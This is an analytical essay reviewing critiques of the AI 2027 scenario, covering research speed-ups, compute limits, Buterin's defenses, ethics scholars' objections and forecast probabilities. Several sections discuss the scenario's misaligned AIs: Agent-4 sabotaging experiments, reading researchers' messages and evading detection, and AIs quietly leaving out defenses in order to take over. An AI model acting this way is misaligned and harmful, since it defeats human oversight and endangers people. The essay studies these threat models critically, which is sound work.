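However large *k* gets, S can never exceed 1/*u*, so a 250-fold speed-up requires *u* to be no more than 1/250, or 0.4% of the original work. For example, a project that takes 250 working days, about a year, would take one day if AI did 249 days' worth of the work instantly and one day's worth stayed at human speed. If two days' worth stayed at human speed, the speed-up would drop to 125-fold. The 0.4% limit assumes that everything else takes no time. If the rest becomes 500 times faster instead, no more than 0.2% can stay at the old speed. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the limit is 0.05% even if the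 rest takes no time.

Newman thought AI research was too varied for this. Besides running experiments, people collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and judge whether a model's answers are any good. In the comments, he gave the example of 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is much better than people at 190 of them but no real help with the other 10, those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can speed up at most 100-fold. In his experience, engineers often run into Amdahl's law when trying to make a system just twice as fast.

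The authors had anticipated part of this in their takeoff forecast. They imagined an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but cannot help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. By Amdahl's law, this AI could at most double the speed of research. But if it chooses much better experiments, the same work produces more progress, and the gain can be more than twofold. Lu (2026) points out in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* that the classical law assumes a fixed division of the work, whereas the AI in this example changes what work needs doing. Newman accepted that such gains were sometimes possible, but not for every bottleneck. He also expected AI to develop good judgment about experiments well after the ability to run them.

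Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a different reply from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, better than the best human researchers. It can do any task people can do, better and faster, so there is no leftover 0.4%. He compared this with pure mathematics, which needs hardly any equipment. If a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians ran at a thousand times human speed, he would expect mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster, however varied the work is.

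A commenter applied the same idea to Newman's 200 activities. If the AI is only as good as people at the 10 stubborn ones but works 30 times faster, the limit rises from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. The commenter still thought AI 2027 overestimated the speed-ups and, somewhat, the time humans would need without AI, and on balance expected a slower takeoff.

In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman largely conceded, withdrawing his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, while Greenblatt thought an AI that qualified would probably have to match or beat top human experts at basically everything except vision.

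But a broader definition makes the milestone harder to reach. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be superhuman at nearly everything, its developers must build it without such an AI to help them. The authors allowed 3.4 years of human work to get there from a superhuman coder, partly because they guessed that whatever had worked for coding might also work for research with some extra tinkering. Lifland also conceded that the supplement did not thoroughly justify why skill at AI research would carry over to other fields, because the team "didn't get around to it". Greenblatt's reply answers the objection from Amdahl's law for an AI that meets the definition, but it doesn't show how soon such an AI will exist.

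### The shortage of computing power

Greenblatt thought Newman should have concentrated on computing power. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips does not grow in proportion to the number of researchers. The authors agree that this matters a lot. *Why America Wins* describes a case in which AI multiplies the research workforce by a thousand, with each AI as productive as the best human researchers. Progress becomes only 25 times faster because the supply of chips stays the same.

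To get from 25-fold to 250-fold, AI has to learn much more from each experiment. In Greenblatt's rough calculation, the best employee at an AI company is probably ten times better at using computing power than a typical one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would be 10 × 10, or 100, times better than that employee. He thought it reasonable to extrapolate this far because he saw no sign of the gains slowing within the human range.

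The dispute on this point remains open because the tenfold difference is a guess, and the calculation extends it into a range where there are no researchers to observe. The best researchers may already choose experiments about as well as the evidence allows. Newman accepted that his doubts might be a failure of intuition, but still wondered whether such speed-ups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of chips, human data and human experts.

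One commenter answered with another thought experiment, about an AI company with OpenAI's computing power but only 300 employees, all mediocre and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI, so a company with many faster and better researchers should make much faster progress. The team's blog later ran a post on this idea, listed in AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* (2025) as "Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation". The comparison shows that labor matters, but it isn't clearly symmetrical, because the slow company would leave most of its chips idle while the fast one would soon run out of them.

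Some of the remaining work is also physical. Another commenter on Newman's first post described the technicians who replace failed processors, lay cables and track down overheating servers during a training run. Even an AI that is superhuman at every research task would need a robot or a person to replace a broken part.

### Why Agent-4 lets itself be caught

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 lets researchers lock the memory its copies share in the slowdown ending. He argued that Agent-4 knows how the researchers detect misalignment, and that its cybersecurity work could let it read their messages about the evidence.

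Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it before publication but left the story unchanged because he saw several ways around it. Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics. The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could react. An earlier escape attempt would have been very risky. He also noted that the race ending already shows an AI that uses politics successfully, so readers could treat Wei Dai's point as an objection only to the slowdown ending.

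His explanations are plausible, but in all of them the hopeful ending depends on some weakness in Agent-4 or on unusual care by the committee. Humans survive in that ending partly because an AI much better than they are at research misses its chance to stop them. This makes the hopeful ending less likely but doesn't weaken the case for the other one.

### Buterin on the missing defenders

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized the race ending in *My response to AI 2027*, published on July 10, 2025. He expected slower progress than the scenario describes, but set aside the argument over dates. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. The scenario's own graphics show cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he argued that a world with such medicine should be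 hard to wipe out with a virus in 2030.

He argued that several measures could blunt the biological attack. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant infection tests threefold, and even simple ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut spread 18-fold, which he thought was enough to stop even measles. Constant sequencing of viruses in the environment would also make it hard for a weapon to spread undetected. He conceded that these measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones, but argued that the defense wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that was already in a comfortable position.

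Buterin made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If developers have AI that finds bugs as well as an attacker's does, they can fix the bugs before releasing the software. If people have AI that is loyal to them and checks what they are told, a superintelligent persuader no longer faces an unaided human. (On the podcast Risky Business, Nate Silver had also doubted that AI could manipulate people so well, since good poker players don't let opponents manipulate them. His co-host, Maria Konnikova, replied that this is much harder in real life, where people have to stay open to genuine alliances. The authors answered that their overall forecast did not depend on AI being good at manipulation.)

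Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that nobody in the race ending has a loyal AI. The strongest AIs are all misaligned, and the companies that might have built better ones have fallen behind or gone out of business. If Buterin's defenses get built, the AIs he wants to defend against will build them, and those AIs can quietly leave out whatever would stop them. Kokotajlo thought that even a loyal AI would probably lose if it were six months behind.

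Tom Davidson, who researches AI takeoff, disagreed in the comments, arguing that large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build, so a defender six months behind might still have time. He also suggested testing for sabotage by having human experts list the most promising defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because people would disagree about which omissions were suspicious. As a comparison, he said that OpenAI does little to guard against its own concentration of power and that this causes little alarm.

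A reader who questioned the team on Astral Codex Ten had noticed a related problem, which is that chips in the story remain slow and difficult to make while robots, weapons and medicine advance very quickly from 2028. If physical production is that fast, a trustworthy AI could also install filters and sensors quickly, but if it is slow, the misaligned AI needs longer to build the factories and drones that would let it do without people. In both cases, Buterin's argument works only if the defenders have an AI they can trust. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. This dispute resembles Harms's objection about a single leading company.

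Kokotajlo also conceded that he expected a real takeover to be messier than the one in the story, which the authors had kept simple partly to save words. He accepted that longer timelines would leave more room for defense, and agreed with Buterin that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned should not be the only plan. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, predicting that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defenses and when. A LessWrong user took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*. A year later, the AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, included spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios reported.

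## AI ethics scholars: fan fiction presented as policy advice, April to September 2025

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna rejected the AI 2027 team's picture of AI altogether, while the critics who argued with the team about Amdahl's law or the supply of chips shared much of it. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Hanna is a sociologist and the director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI does today, especially to marginalized people. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they read documents about AI aloud and criticize them. They recorded their episode on AI 2027, *AGI: "Imminent", "Inevitable", and Inane* (2025), on April 21, 18 days after the scenario came out.

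The ethics scholars mainly criticized the idea that AGI is sure to arrive if companies put enough money and data into it. Bender called this "inevitability as hype" and doubted that AGI was possible. If a technology will arrive whatever anyone does, there is little point in asking whether to build it, and the only question left is who gets it first.

AI 2027 invites debate and offers prizes for rival scenarios. Hanna saw no reason to debate people whose every assumption she found absurd, and Bender agreed: "we're gonna ridicule them". They used ridicule deliberately, and 404 Media titled an interview with the pair *Ridicule as Praxis with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna*. They also had a serious reason for it, since Bender thought the AI 2027 team looked like a fringe group but was close to mainstream AI research. The team quotes OpenAI, and reviewers at academic conferences expect researchers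 to compare their work with OpenAI's models. Bender wanted serious researchers to shun such people and explain publicly how they differ from them.

The hosts' ridicule left little time for checking whether AI 2027's claims had support. They read extracts for about an hour, jumped ahead to the race ending, gave the slowdown ending a few minutes, and glanced at one of the five supplements before going back to the story. The authors do not appear to have replied to them directly, but AI 2027 anticipates several of their objections, so most of the replies below come from its text.

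### Numbers, datacenters and driverless cars

Hanna noted that the motto of Alexander's blog is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. She said people in his circle think of themselves as dedicated Bayesians when "these numbers are completely made up". Later she asked where AI 2027 got its figure for the computing power used to train Agent-1, and said she saw no sources.

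The figures in that passage have footnotes, and a supplement forecasts computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that their forecast for 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and that events after 2026 are "inherently much less predictable". So Hanna was wrong about the early numbers but closer to the truth about 2027, because the takeoff depends on estimates of things nobody has data on, such as the 95 years that unaided humans would need to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence.

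Several of the hosts' other doubts were factual, and most of these have held up poorly. Hanna thought Microsoft and many other companies were already scaling back datacenter construction, but investment went on to exceed even Aschenbrenner's forecast. Bender doubted that text generators were close to doing real programming, because a computer science degree also teaches testing, algorithm design and software engineering. By June 2026, leading models scored about 80% on a demanding test of software engineering.

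Bender also objected to AI 2027 listing self-driving cars that can navigate city streets as an existing technology. She said the real ones get confused if someone puts an orange cone on the hood and need people in Mexico to monitor them. But by early 2025 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than 200,000 paid rides a week in cities including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so AI 2027's description was fair. Bender had a point about cones, since protesters in San Francisco used them to stop driverless cars in 2023. The number of rides also doesn't show how much help the cars get from remote staff.

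These misses are a reason to discount the hosts' confidence about what AI cannot do, but not their objections to the scenario's language, politics and genre.

### Words from psychology

Bender calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines", because they produce likely sequences of words and, in her view, understand none of them. AI 2027 describes the same systems in psychological terms, as models that "learn", acquire "drives" and end up with something like a personality. It often puts such words in quotation marks, which Bender considered a defensive trick for using the words while disowning them.

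AI 2027 defends this vocabulary in a box on "LLM psychology". Nobody can explain a neural network's behavior by reading its code line by line, so researchers observe what it does, guess at the internal structures responsible and use those guesses to predict what it will do next. A footnote adds that the story doesn't depend on whether AIs truly understand anything, and that readers who object can pretend the text says "behaves as if it understands" instead.

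Bender thought this footnote was an attempt to get around the problem. She argued that it matters greatly whether people trust a model's output or recognize it as synthetic text. She is right that this matters when someone is deciding whether to take a chatbot's advice. But the danger in AI 2027 comes from what Agent-4 does. If a program sabotages an experiment, the experiment fails whether or not the program understands what it is doing.

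However, the footnote leaves a gap. Saying that someone has a drive for knowledge also implies that they will pursue it in new situations as well as familiar ones. A model that behaves as if it had drives in the situations its developers have tested may not do so elsewhere, and the plot needs Agent-4's drives to carry over to an entirely new situation. AI 2027 partly acknowledges this, since its fictional researchers suspect that "true goals" is a massive oversimplification but have no better theory. The disagreement that matters for the forecast is about how reliably such patterns carry over, and experiments can investigate that without settling what understanding is.

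### China and the crowd in Washington

Hanna compared the chapter "China Wakes Up" to propaganda for immigration restrictions from around 1900. Bender noticed that some footnotes about Chinese spies include the caveat that they may be acting under coercion. She took this as a sign that the authors knew they were doing something distasteful.

Much of AI 2027 is less hostile to China than this suggests. It ranks China's intelligence agencies among the best in the world and praises what DeepCent achieves with few chips. In the scenario, Russia tries to steal the same model, and the United States launches cyberattacks of its own. A story in which a government steals valuable technology isn't necessarily prejudiced. But AI 2027 also mentions "legions of CCP spies who have infiltrated OpenBrain for years", which could easily feed suspicion of Chinese-born researchers.

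The slowdown ending, which the hosts barely discussed, is the best evidence for their complaint. In it, China's government falls in an AI-assisted coup and Washington plainly runs the world government. AI 2027 presents this as a more hopeful outcome, but a Chinese reader might disagree. Chan's testimony to Congress also suggests that the story exaggerates Beijing's interest in AGI.

Hanna, who studies protest, was especially annoyed by a line about a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. She argued that people protest about their jobs, the economy and other things that affect their lives, while AI 2027 depicts a crowd opposed to AI in the abstract. She saw the public in the scenario as background characters from a video game. She also said 10,000 people is not many for Washington, where protests against the Iraq War drew 300,000. A listener pointed out in the live chat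 that the word "union" never appears in the scenario.

She was a little unfair about the protest, because the same sentence says that many people fear losing their jobs to the next wave of AIs. But the public's part in the story is small, mostly as a source of anger that officials have to consider. In a description of their podcast's November 16, 2026 episode, Bender and Hanna wrote that voters in the recent US elections had widely rejected AI boosters and datacenter construction. If so, opposition to AI developed much as Hanna expected, through ordinary politics and in response to construction near people's homes.

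Bender also complained that the scenario's president, who must be Donald Trump, calmly weighs his advisers' memos, with none of the chaos of the real administration. Harms, who took AI 2027 far more seriously, had made almost the same objection.

### TESCREAL and the authors' circle

Early in the episode, Bender called the authors "TESCREALists". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these seek to improve or transcend the human body with technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the pursuit of AGI and that the ideas behind it come less from science than from a politics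 friendly to authoritarianism and a new form of eugenics.

The label mostly fits the authors' backgrounds. Kokotajlo published his 2021 scenario on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist movement, and Alexander is one of that movement's best-known writers. Larsen used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. The PDF edition of AI 2027 credits its design to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. There is also a financial connection, since Astral Codex Ten lists Jonas Vollmer, an investor at a venture capital firm that put money into Anthropic early on, as a member of the project.

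None of this makes the forecast false. Rationalists can be right about chips, and an investor in Anthropic gains little from a story in which a leading AI company destroys humanity, unless readers conclude that the technology must be very valuable. But the authors' shared background makes their agreement weaker evidence, because five people who have read the same books and argued on the same forum can easily share a mistake. They consulted more than a hundred other people, including the skeptic Gary Marcus, which helps to the extent that the final text took account of the objections.

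The hosts' best example of the authors' philosophy entering the plot was a line about the light cone, the region of space that anything leaving Earth could ever reach. Agent-5 decides to postpone colonizing space because a delay of a few years would put only a tiny fraction of it out of reach. Bender found it telling that a superintelligence arrives at the same beliefs as the longtermists who invented it. But longtermists care about the far future because of the people who might live then, while Agent-5 cares about it for the resources, which an AI could want for almost any large project. AI 2027 does assume that the AI's projects will be large and have no natural end, an assumption with a long history in the authors' circle.

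### Why Bender called it fan fiction

During the episode, a listener described AI 2027 as some of the worst fan fiction he had ever read, and Bender called it bad fan fiction. She explained the comparison on September 5 in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025), which also applies it to a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous AI capabilities. Fan fiction uses another author's characters and settings. Its readers already know and care about that world, so the writer can concentrate on one part of the story and leave the rest unexplained.

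Bender thinks AI 2027 works in the same way. She traces its imagined world to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others she counts as TESCREALists, and thinks the story makes sense only to readers who know that world's logic. She supposes that its authors are too deep in their own fandom to notice this. She says fan fiction can be excellent, and she withdrew the word "bad" because an outsider to a fandom can't judge its works. She ends by calling AI 2027 "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" that masquerades as science or serious policy advice. Later that month, Hanna and Bender (2025) recorded another episode on how science fiction has influenced people who promote AI.

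"Dishonest" and "disguised" are different accusations, and the first is hard to reconcile with the rest of what Bender says, because people who don't notice that they are writing fan fiction can't be lying about it. In April, she and Hanna had both called the scenario "earnest", and Hanna found it upsetting because people believe it and want to use it to influence policy.

"Disguised" is more plausible, but AI 2027 is fairly open about being speculative. It calls itself a scenario, invents its main company, says that it shows one of many possible futures and describes its own task as impossible. It also claims to aim for accuracy, which a novelist would not. Lifland told AXRP that the invented details serve a purpose, because a specific statement, though less likely to be true than a vague one, gives people a hypothesis to examine. But graphs, footnotes and dates can make readers forget how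 unlikely the details are.

Bender also suggests that the story depends on what its readers already believe, and she is right that the plot sometimes relies on shared belief where it needs an argument. Lifland has conceded that the team never thoroughly justified the step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else. Readers of Bostrom are used to taking that step, so they may not notice the missing argument. But AI 2027 does explain a lot to newcomers, including how developers train neural networks and why reasoning in English is easier to monitor than strings of numbers. It also reached well beyond its supposed fandom, to Vice President Vance among others.

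Bender considers AI 2027's polished website a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers. She is right about the ambition, since its authors hope to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". But AI 2027 says that it makes no recommendations, and its authors published no plan until July 2026, so there was very little policy advice behind the story in April 2025.

### A long history of inevitable technologies

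In January 2025, three months before AI 2027, two political scientists at Georgetown University published *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of the kind of prediction that annoyed Bender and Hanna (Fisher and Severini, 2025). It begins with the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 how quickly coal output was doubling and derived a general law of acceleration. By 1909 he was predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

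The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was coming, and thought it unimportant that nobody could say how. Ten years later he added that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build it first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then tried to present the idea as a law of nature. Any single technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he argued that each new one takes over from the last and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He expected the singularity in the mid-2040s.

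Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong version of this belief, which treats the transformation as certain, from a weak version, which treats it as likely. They suspect that the weak version draws more on the strong one than its proponents admit. Bostrom, for example, rejected Kurzweil's law in his book *Superintelligence* and relied on expert surveys instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters themselves. People who already took the singularity seriously may have been overrepresented, in which case the results would reflect their existing belief while seeming more respectable.

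AI 2027 fits the weak version, since its authors give probabilities. But the chief executives whose forecasts they cite include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had publicly endorsed Bostrom's book, so his agreement with the authors is not independent evidence.

The hosts were also partly right about inevitability. The two endings differ in who controls superintelligence, but it arrives in both, and nobody in the story gets to decide against building it. The committee first gets a choice in October 2027, when Agent-4 already exists, and even in the slowdown ending a superintelligent successor is running six months later.

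Belief in a race can also help create one. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. AI 2027 dramatizes that process in its race between OpenBrain and DeepCent, and might contribute to it if officials take the race for granted.

Past failed predictions don't show that a new one is wrong. Adams extrapolated from coal to all of human thought over more than a century, while AI 2027 extrapolates from measurements of AI for about two years before its forecast becomes more speculative. Skeptics have also made bad predictions. In the early 2000s, Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent opponent, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but it is now around 92% in the United States.

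### Fictions that attract money

Two later papers look at how stories about AI affect investors and governments. Like Fisher and Severini's paper, they don't discuss AI 2027, so applying them to it requires inference.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", meaning something imaginary that people in science and technology present with their field's authority, so that others don't recognize it as fiction. Such fictions make a machine that doesn't exist yet seem almost within reach, and investors and officials act on that impression. He points out that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, the largest private funding round ever for a technology startup, while experts still disagreed about what AGI meant.

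Ordinary hype collapses when the product disappoints people, but in his account "deep hype" survives because its promises are too vague and distant to check. Warnings of extinction help sustain it. He calls these warnings "wishful worries", imagined threats that draw attention away from current problems and let technology leaders pose as guardians of the future.

A fiction with scientific authority is close to Bender's idea of a disguise, and the description fits the look of AI 2027, with its charts and supplements. The definition of deep hype fits much less well, because AI 2027 gives months and percentages, and its authors wanted people to be able to judge later who was right. It would start to resemble deep hype if they kept postponing the date without admitting that the forecast had failed.

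His argument also assumes part of what is in dispute. He writes that AGI functions as a sociotechnical fiction precisely because it isn't technically feasible. He cites several researchers who believe this, but AI 2027 argues at length that they are wrong, and calling AGI a fiction doesn't answer that argument. His explanation of who benefits from belief in AGI is stronger, because investors can profit from the promise of AGI whether or not it is exaggerated.

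### Stories that steer governments

The other paper, *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), uses the concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of the future that institutions adopt and that then shapes which policies seem possible. It compares three manifestos: one from MIRI that warns of extinction, one by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that celebrates technological growth, and one from DAIR that calls for research that serves marginalized communities.

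They found determinism in all three manifestos, including the one from Hanna's own institute. Each presents the future as settled unless the world adopts its solution. MIRI expects catastrophe without a global halt, while Andreessen expects prosperity if governments keep out of the way. DAIR rejects the idea that technology has a fixed course, but it expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless people radically change how research works.

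This weakens the hosts' position somewhat, but the comparison is too strict on DAIR. Predicting that something will happen unless people act is also a way of urging them to act, and AI 2027 can be defended on the same grounds. The more useful difference is that only DAIR treats refusing to build a technology as a legitimate choice. That helps explain why Hanna and Bender thought the scenario presented its future as inevitable, while its authors thought they were offering alternatives.

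Oldenburg and Papyshev see traces of these visions in policy, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the computing power needed to train a model as a trigger for regulation. They admit that they can't show how such ideas reach policymakers, and they examined only one text from each camp. AI 2027 did reach the White House, since Vance said he had read it, but that doesn't show that it influenced anyone there.

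### Do extinction stories distract people?

Much of this criticism rests on the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and surveillance. In 2023 Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American that people should focus on real harms over "end-of-humanity hype". Nature published a similar editorial that year, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* cautioned that the stories in Bostrom's book and others like it, though vivid and easy to talk about, don't necessarily describe the greatest risk.

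Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The results came out on April 17, 2025, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, four days before Bender and Hanna recorded their episode. Hoes and Gilardi cite Bender and Hanna's Scientific American article as a source of the claim.

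Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

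| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms after extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 (5-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood +0.36, impact −0.42 (10-point scales) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (5-point scale) and +0.14 (10-point scale), likelihood +0.07, impact +0.11 (10-point scales) |

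Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. The other is a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It is the only result that looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the larger experiment a month later. In that last experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

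This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took it further and concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

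Her caution is justified, because a person can rate two dangers highly at once, but a regulator with ten staff or a newspaper with one front page has to choose between them. Bender's essay complains about distracted policymakers, but the experiments recruited members of the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise finds that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

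Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than reading AI 2027, which has characters, dates and a plot. To find out whether the scenario itself distracted officials, researchers would have to compare what agencies and funders worked on before and after reading it, and identify what they dropped because of it.

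## Whether a detailed story can be a forecast, May 2025 onward

Gary Marcus agreed with Bender that AI 2027 is fiction, but he shared the AI 2027 team's worry that the world is unprepared for AI that people cannot control. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he welcomed the attempt to get people "off of their couches" but wished they would take the scenario less seriously because it is "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He said he read only a little of the draft, so his name on the team's list of reviewers is weak evidence that skeptics shaped the text.

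Marcus thinks AI 2027 uses storytelling where it needs argument. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identified several of its techniques. It combines a story with the graphs and citations of a scientific paper, which reminds him of Michael Crichton's thrillers. It describes AI in neutral terms early on and in emotional, human terms later. When a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the scene moves to the White House, where the president has seen it in a briefing.

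Marcus also complains that the story never explains how OpenBrain builds each agent. Agent-2 improves by training on data that other copies of Agent-2 produce. This works in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check an AI's account of what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. For Agent-3, he finds only "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" about neuralese and a new training loop.

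Marcus's criticism is too harsh on the loop, which AI 2027 does explain. Harms, who admires the scenario, was fairly confident that the loop would work. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* he called neuralese "a point of major uncertainty", because training such a model efficiently would require a new algorithm. Marcus has a point about neuralese, since describing what a breakthrough would do gives no reason to expect it in March 2027.

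Marcus called it inexcusable for forecasters to ignore the field's long history of missed deadlines, such as the driverless cars that were supposed to be everywhere by 2017. But he underestimated agents like Agent-1, which he expected to spend years as demonstrations that still needed debugging. By 2026 such agents were a fast-growing business, and Lifland told AXRP that he was impressed by the revenue growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

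Farhadi made a similar complaint in the column that The Star reprinted. He was "all for projections and forecasts", but he thought this one ignored how AI was actually developing. The column gives no details, so his objection is hard to test. Roose had a more specific doubt. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon and noted that some crazy-seeming predictions about AI had come true, but he wasn't convinced that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills it needs. Lifland has since conceded a similar gap.

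### Who gains from the fear

Marcus also argues that frightening people with imminent superintelligence speeds up the race the authors want to slow. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that AGI is near, and an independent group that says so gives the companies free marketing. A plot about conflict between the US and China also gives hawks in both countries a reason to fund whoever moves fastest. Marcus would prefer an international project on safe AI, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN.

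Marcus offers no evidence that any investor or official acted this way because of AI 2027. Vance's doubt about pausing comes closest to an example, but he may have held it before he read the scenario. AI 2027 denies in a footnote that it is trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that denial is about motives and doesn't address Marcus's worry about the scenario's effects.

"AGI: Probably Not 2027", an essay from August 2025, goes further and reads the scenario as a version of OpenAI's pitch to investors. OpenAI was trying to raise $40 billion. It had lost about $5 billion in 2024 and was on course to lose $8 billion in 2025. At that rate, the new money would last five years. The essay argues that such losses make sense only if research eventually leads to something far more profitable than chatbot subscriptions. AI 2027 describes such a payoff, with OpenBrain, which the essay takes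 to be a lightly fictionalized OpenAI, worth $8 trillion and earning annual revenue of $191 billion by October 2027.

The essay suggests that Kokotajlo still sees the future much as people at OpenAI do, though it does not accuse him of deliberately promoting the company he left. It explains the deadly ending as a dissenter's warning to a movement whose basic beliefs he shares. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to check his assumptions about OpenBrain's lead, as Harms did, but it doesn't show that they are false. A company that needs money and a forecaster who has nothing to gain could both believe that AI will soon automate research, and whether they were right would depend on the same facts.

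In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo addressed the charge that worries about AGI are science fiction. He wrote that critics had been saying this for decades, but that it was getting harder to say with a straight face. The world's biggest technology companies now announce that they will build superintelligence, and the most-cited AI scientists warn that it could kill everyone. The companies' announcements won't persuade a reader who regards them as advertising. The scientists' warnings are better evidence, although citing them is still an appeal to authority. A simpler answer is that resembling science fiction has little to do with whether a claim is true. Novelists wrote about trips to the Moon, which later happened, and about time machines, which nobody has built.

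### Multiplying the steps

Marcus's most precise objection is about probability. He wanted AI 2027 to include an estimate of the chance of each improbable step, such as making agents reliable or inventing neuralese. As an illustration, he imagined eight such steps and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. He multiplied them to get 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion, and concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

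The multiplication is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on the 5%, for which he gives no detailed argument. With eight steps at 50% each, the chance is one in 256, and at 90% each it is 43%.

He is right that a series of likely steps can add up to an unlikely story. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable may still come away thinking the whole story is likely, even though it is unlikely by their own estimates.

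AI 2027 includes some probabilities in its timelines supplement, which Marcus praised as thoughtful. But he pointed out that only one of the three forecasts on the supplement's opening graph gave at least a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. The scenario also depends on other developments.

However, the steps in the story are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research is easier than it looks, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance of coming true. Otherwise research is harder, and each step has a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the chance that all ten come true is now

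½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

This is almost three times as high as before. If the steps could only come true or fail together, the chance would be 80%.

Links between steps also make early successes more informative. If the steps are independent and the first five come true, the other five still have a 33% chance of all coming true. In the linked example the chance is 69%, because five successes suggest that research is easier than it looks. Much of AI 2027 is linked in this way, since an AI that speeds up research makes the next one more likely to arrive on time. The committee's 6–4 vote has less to do with how hard research is, so simple multiplication is fairer for steps like that.

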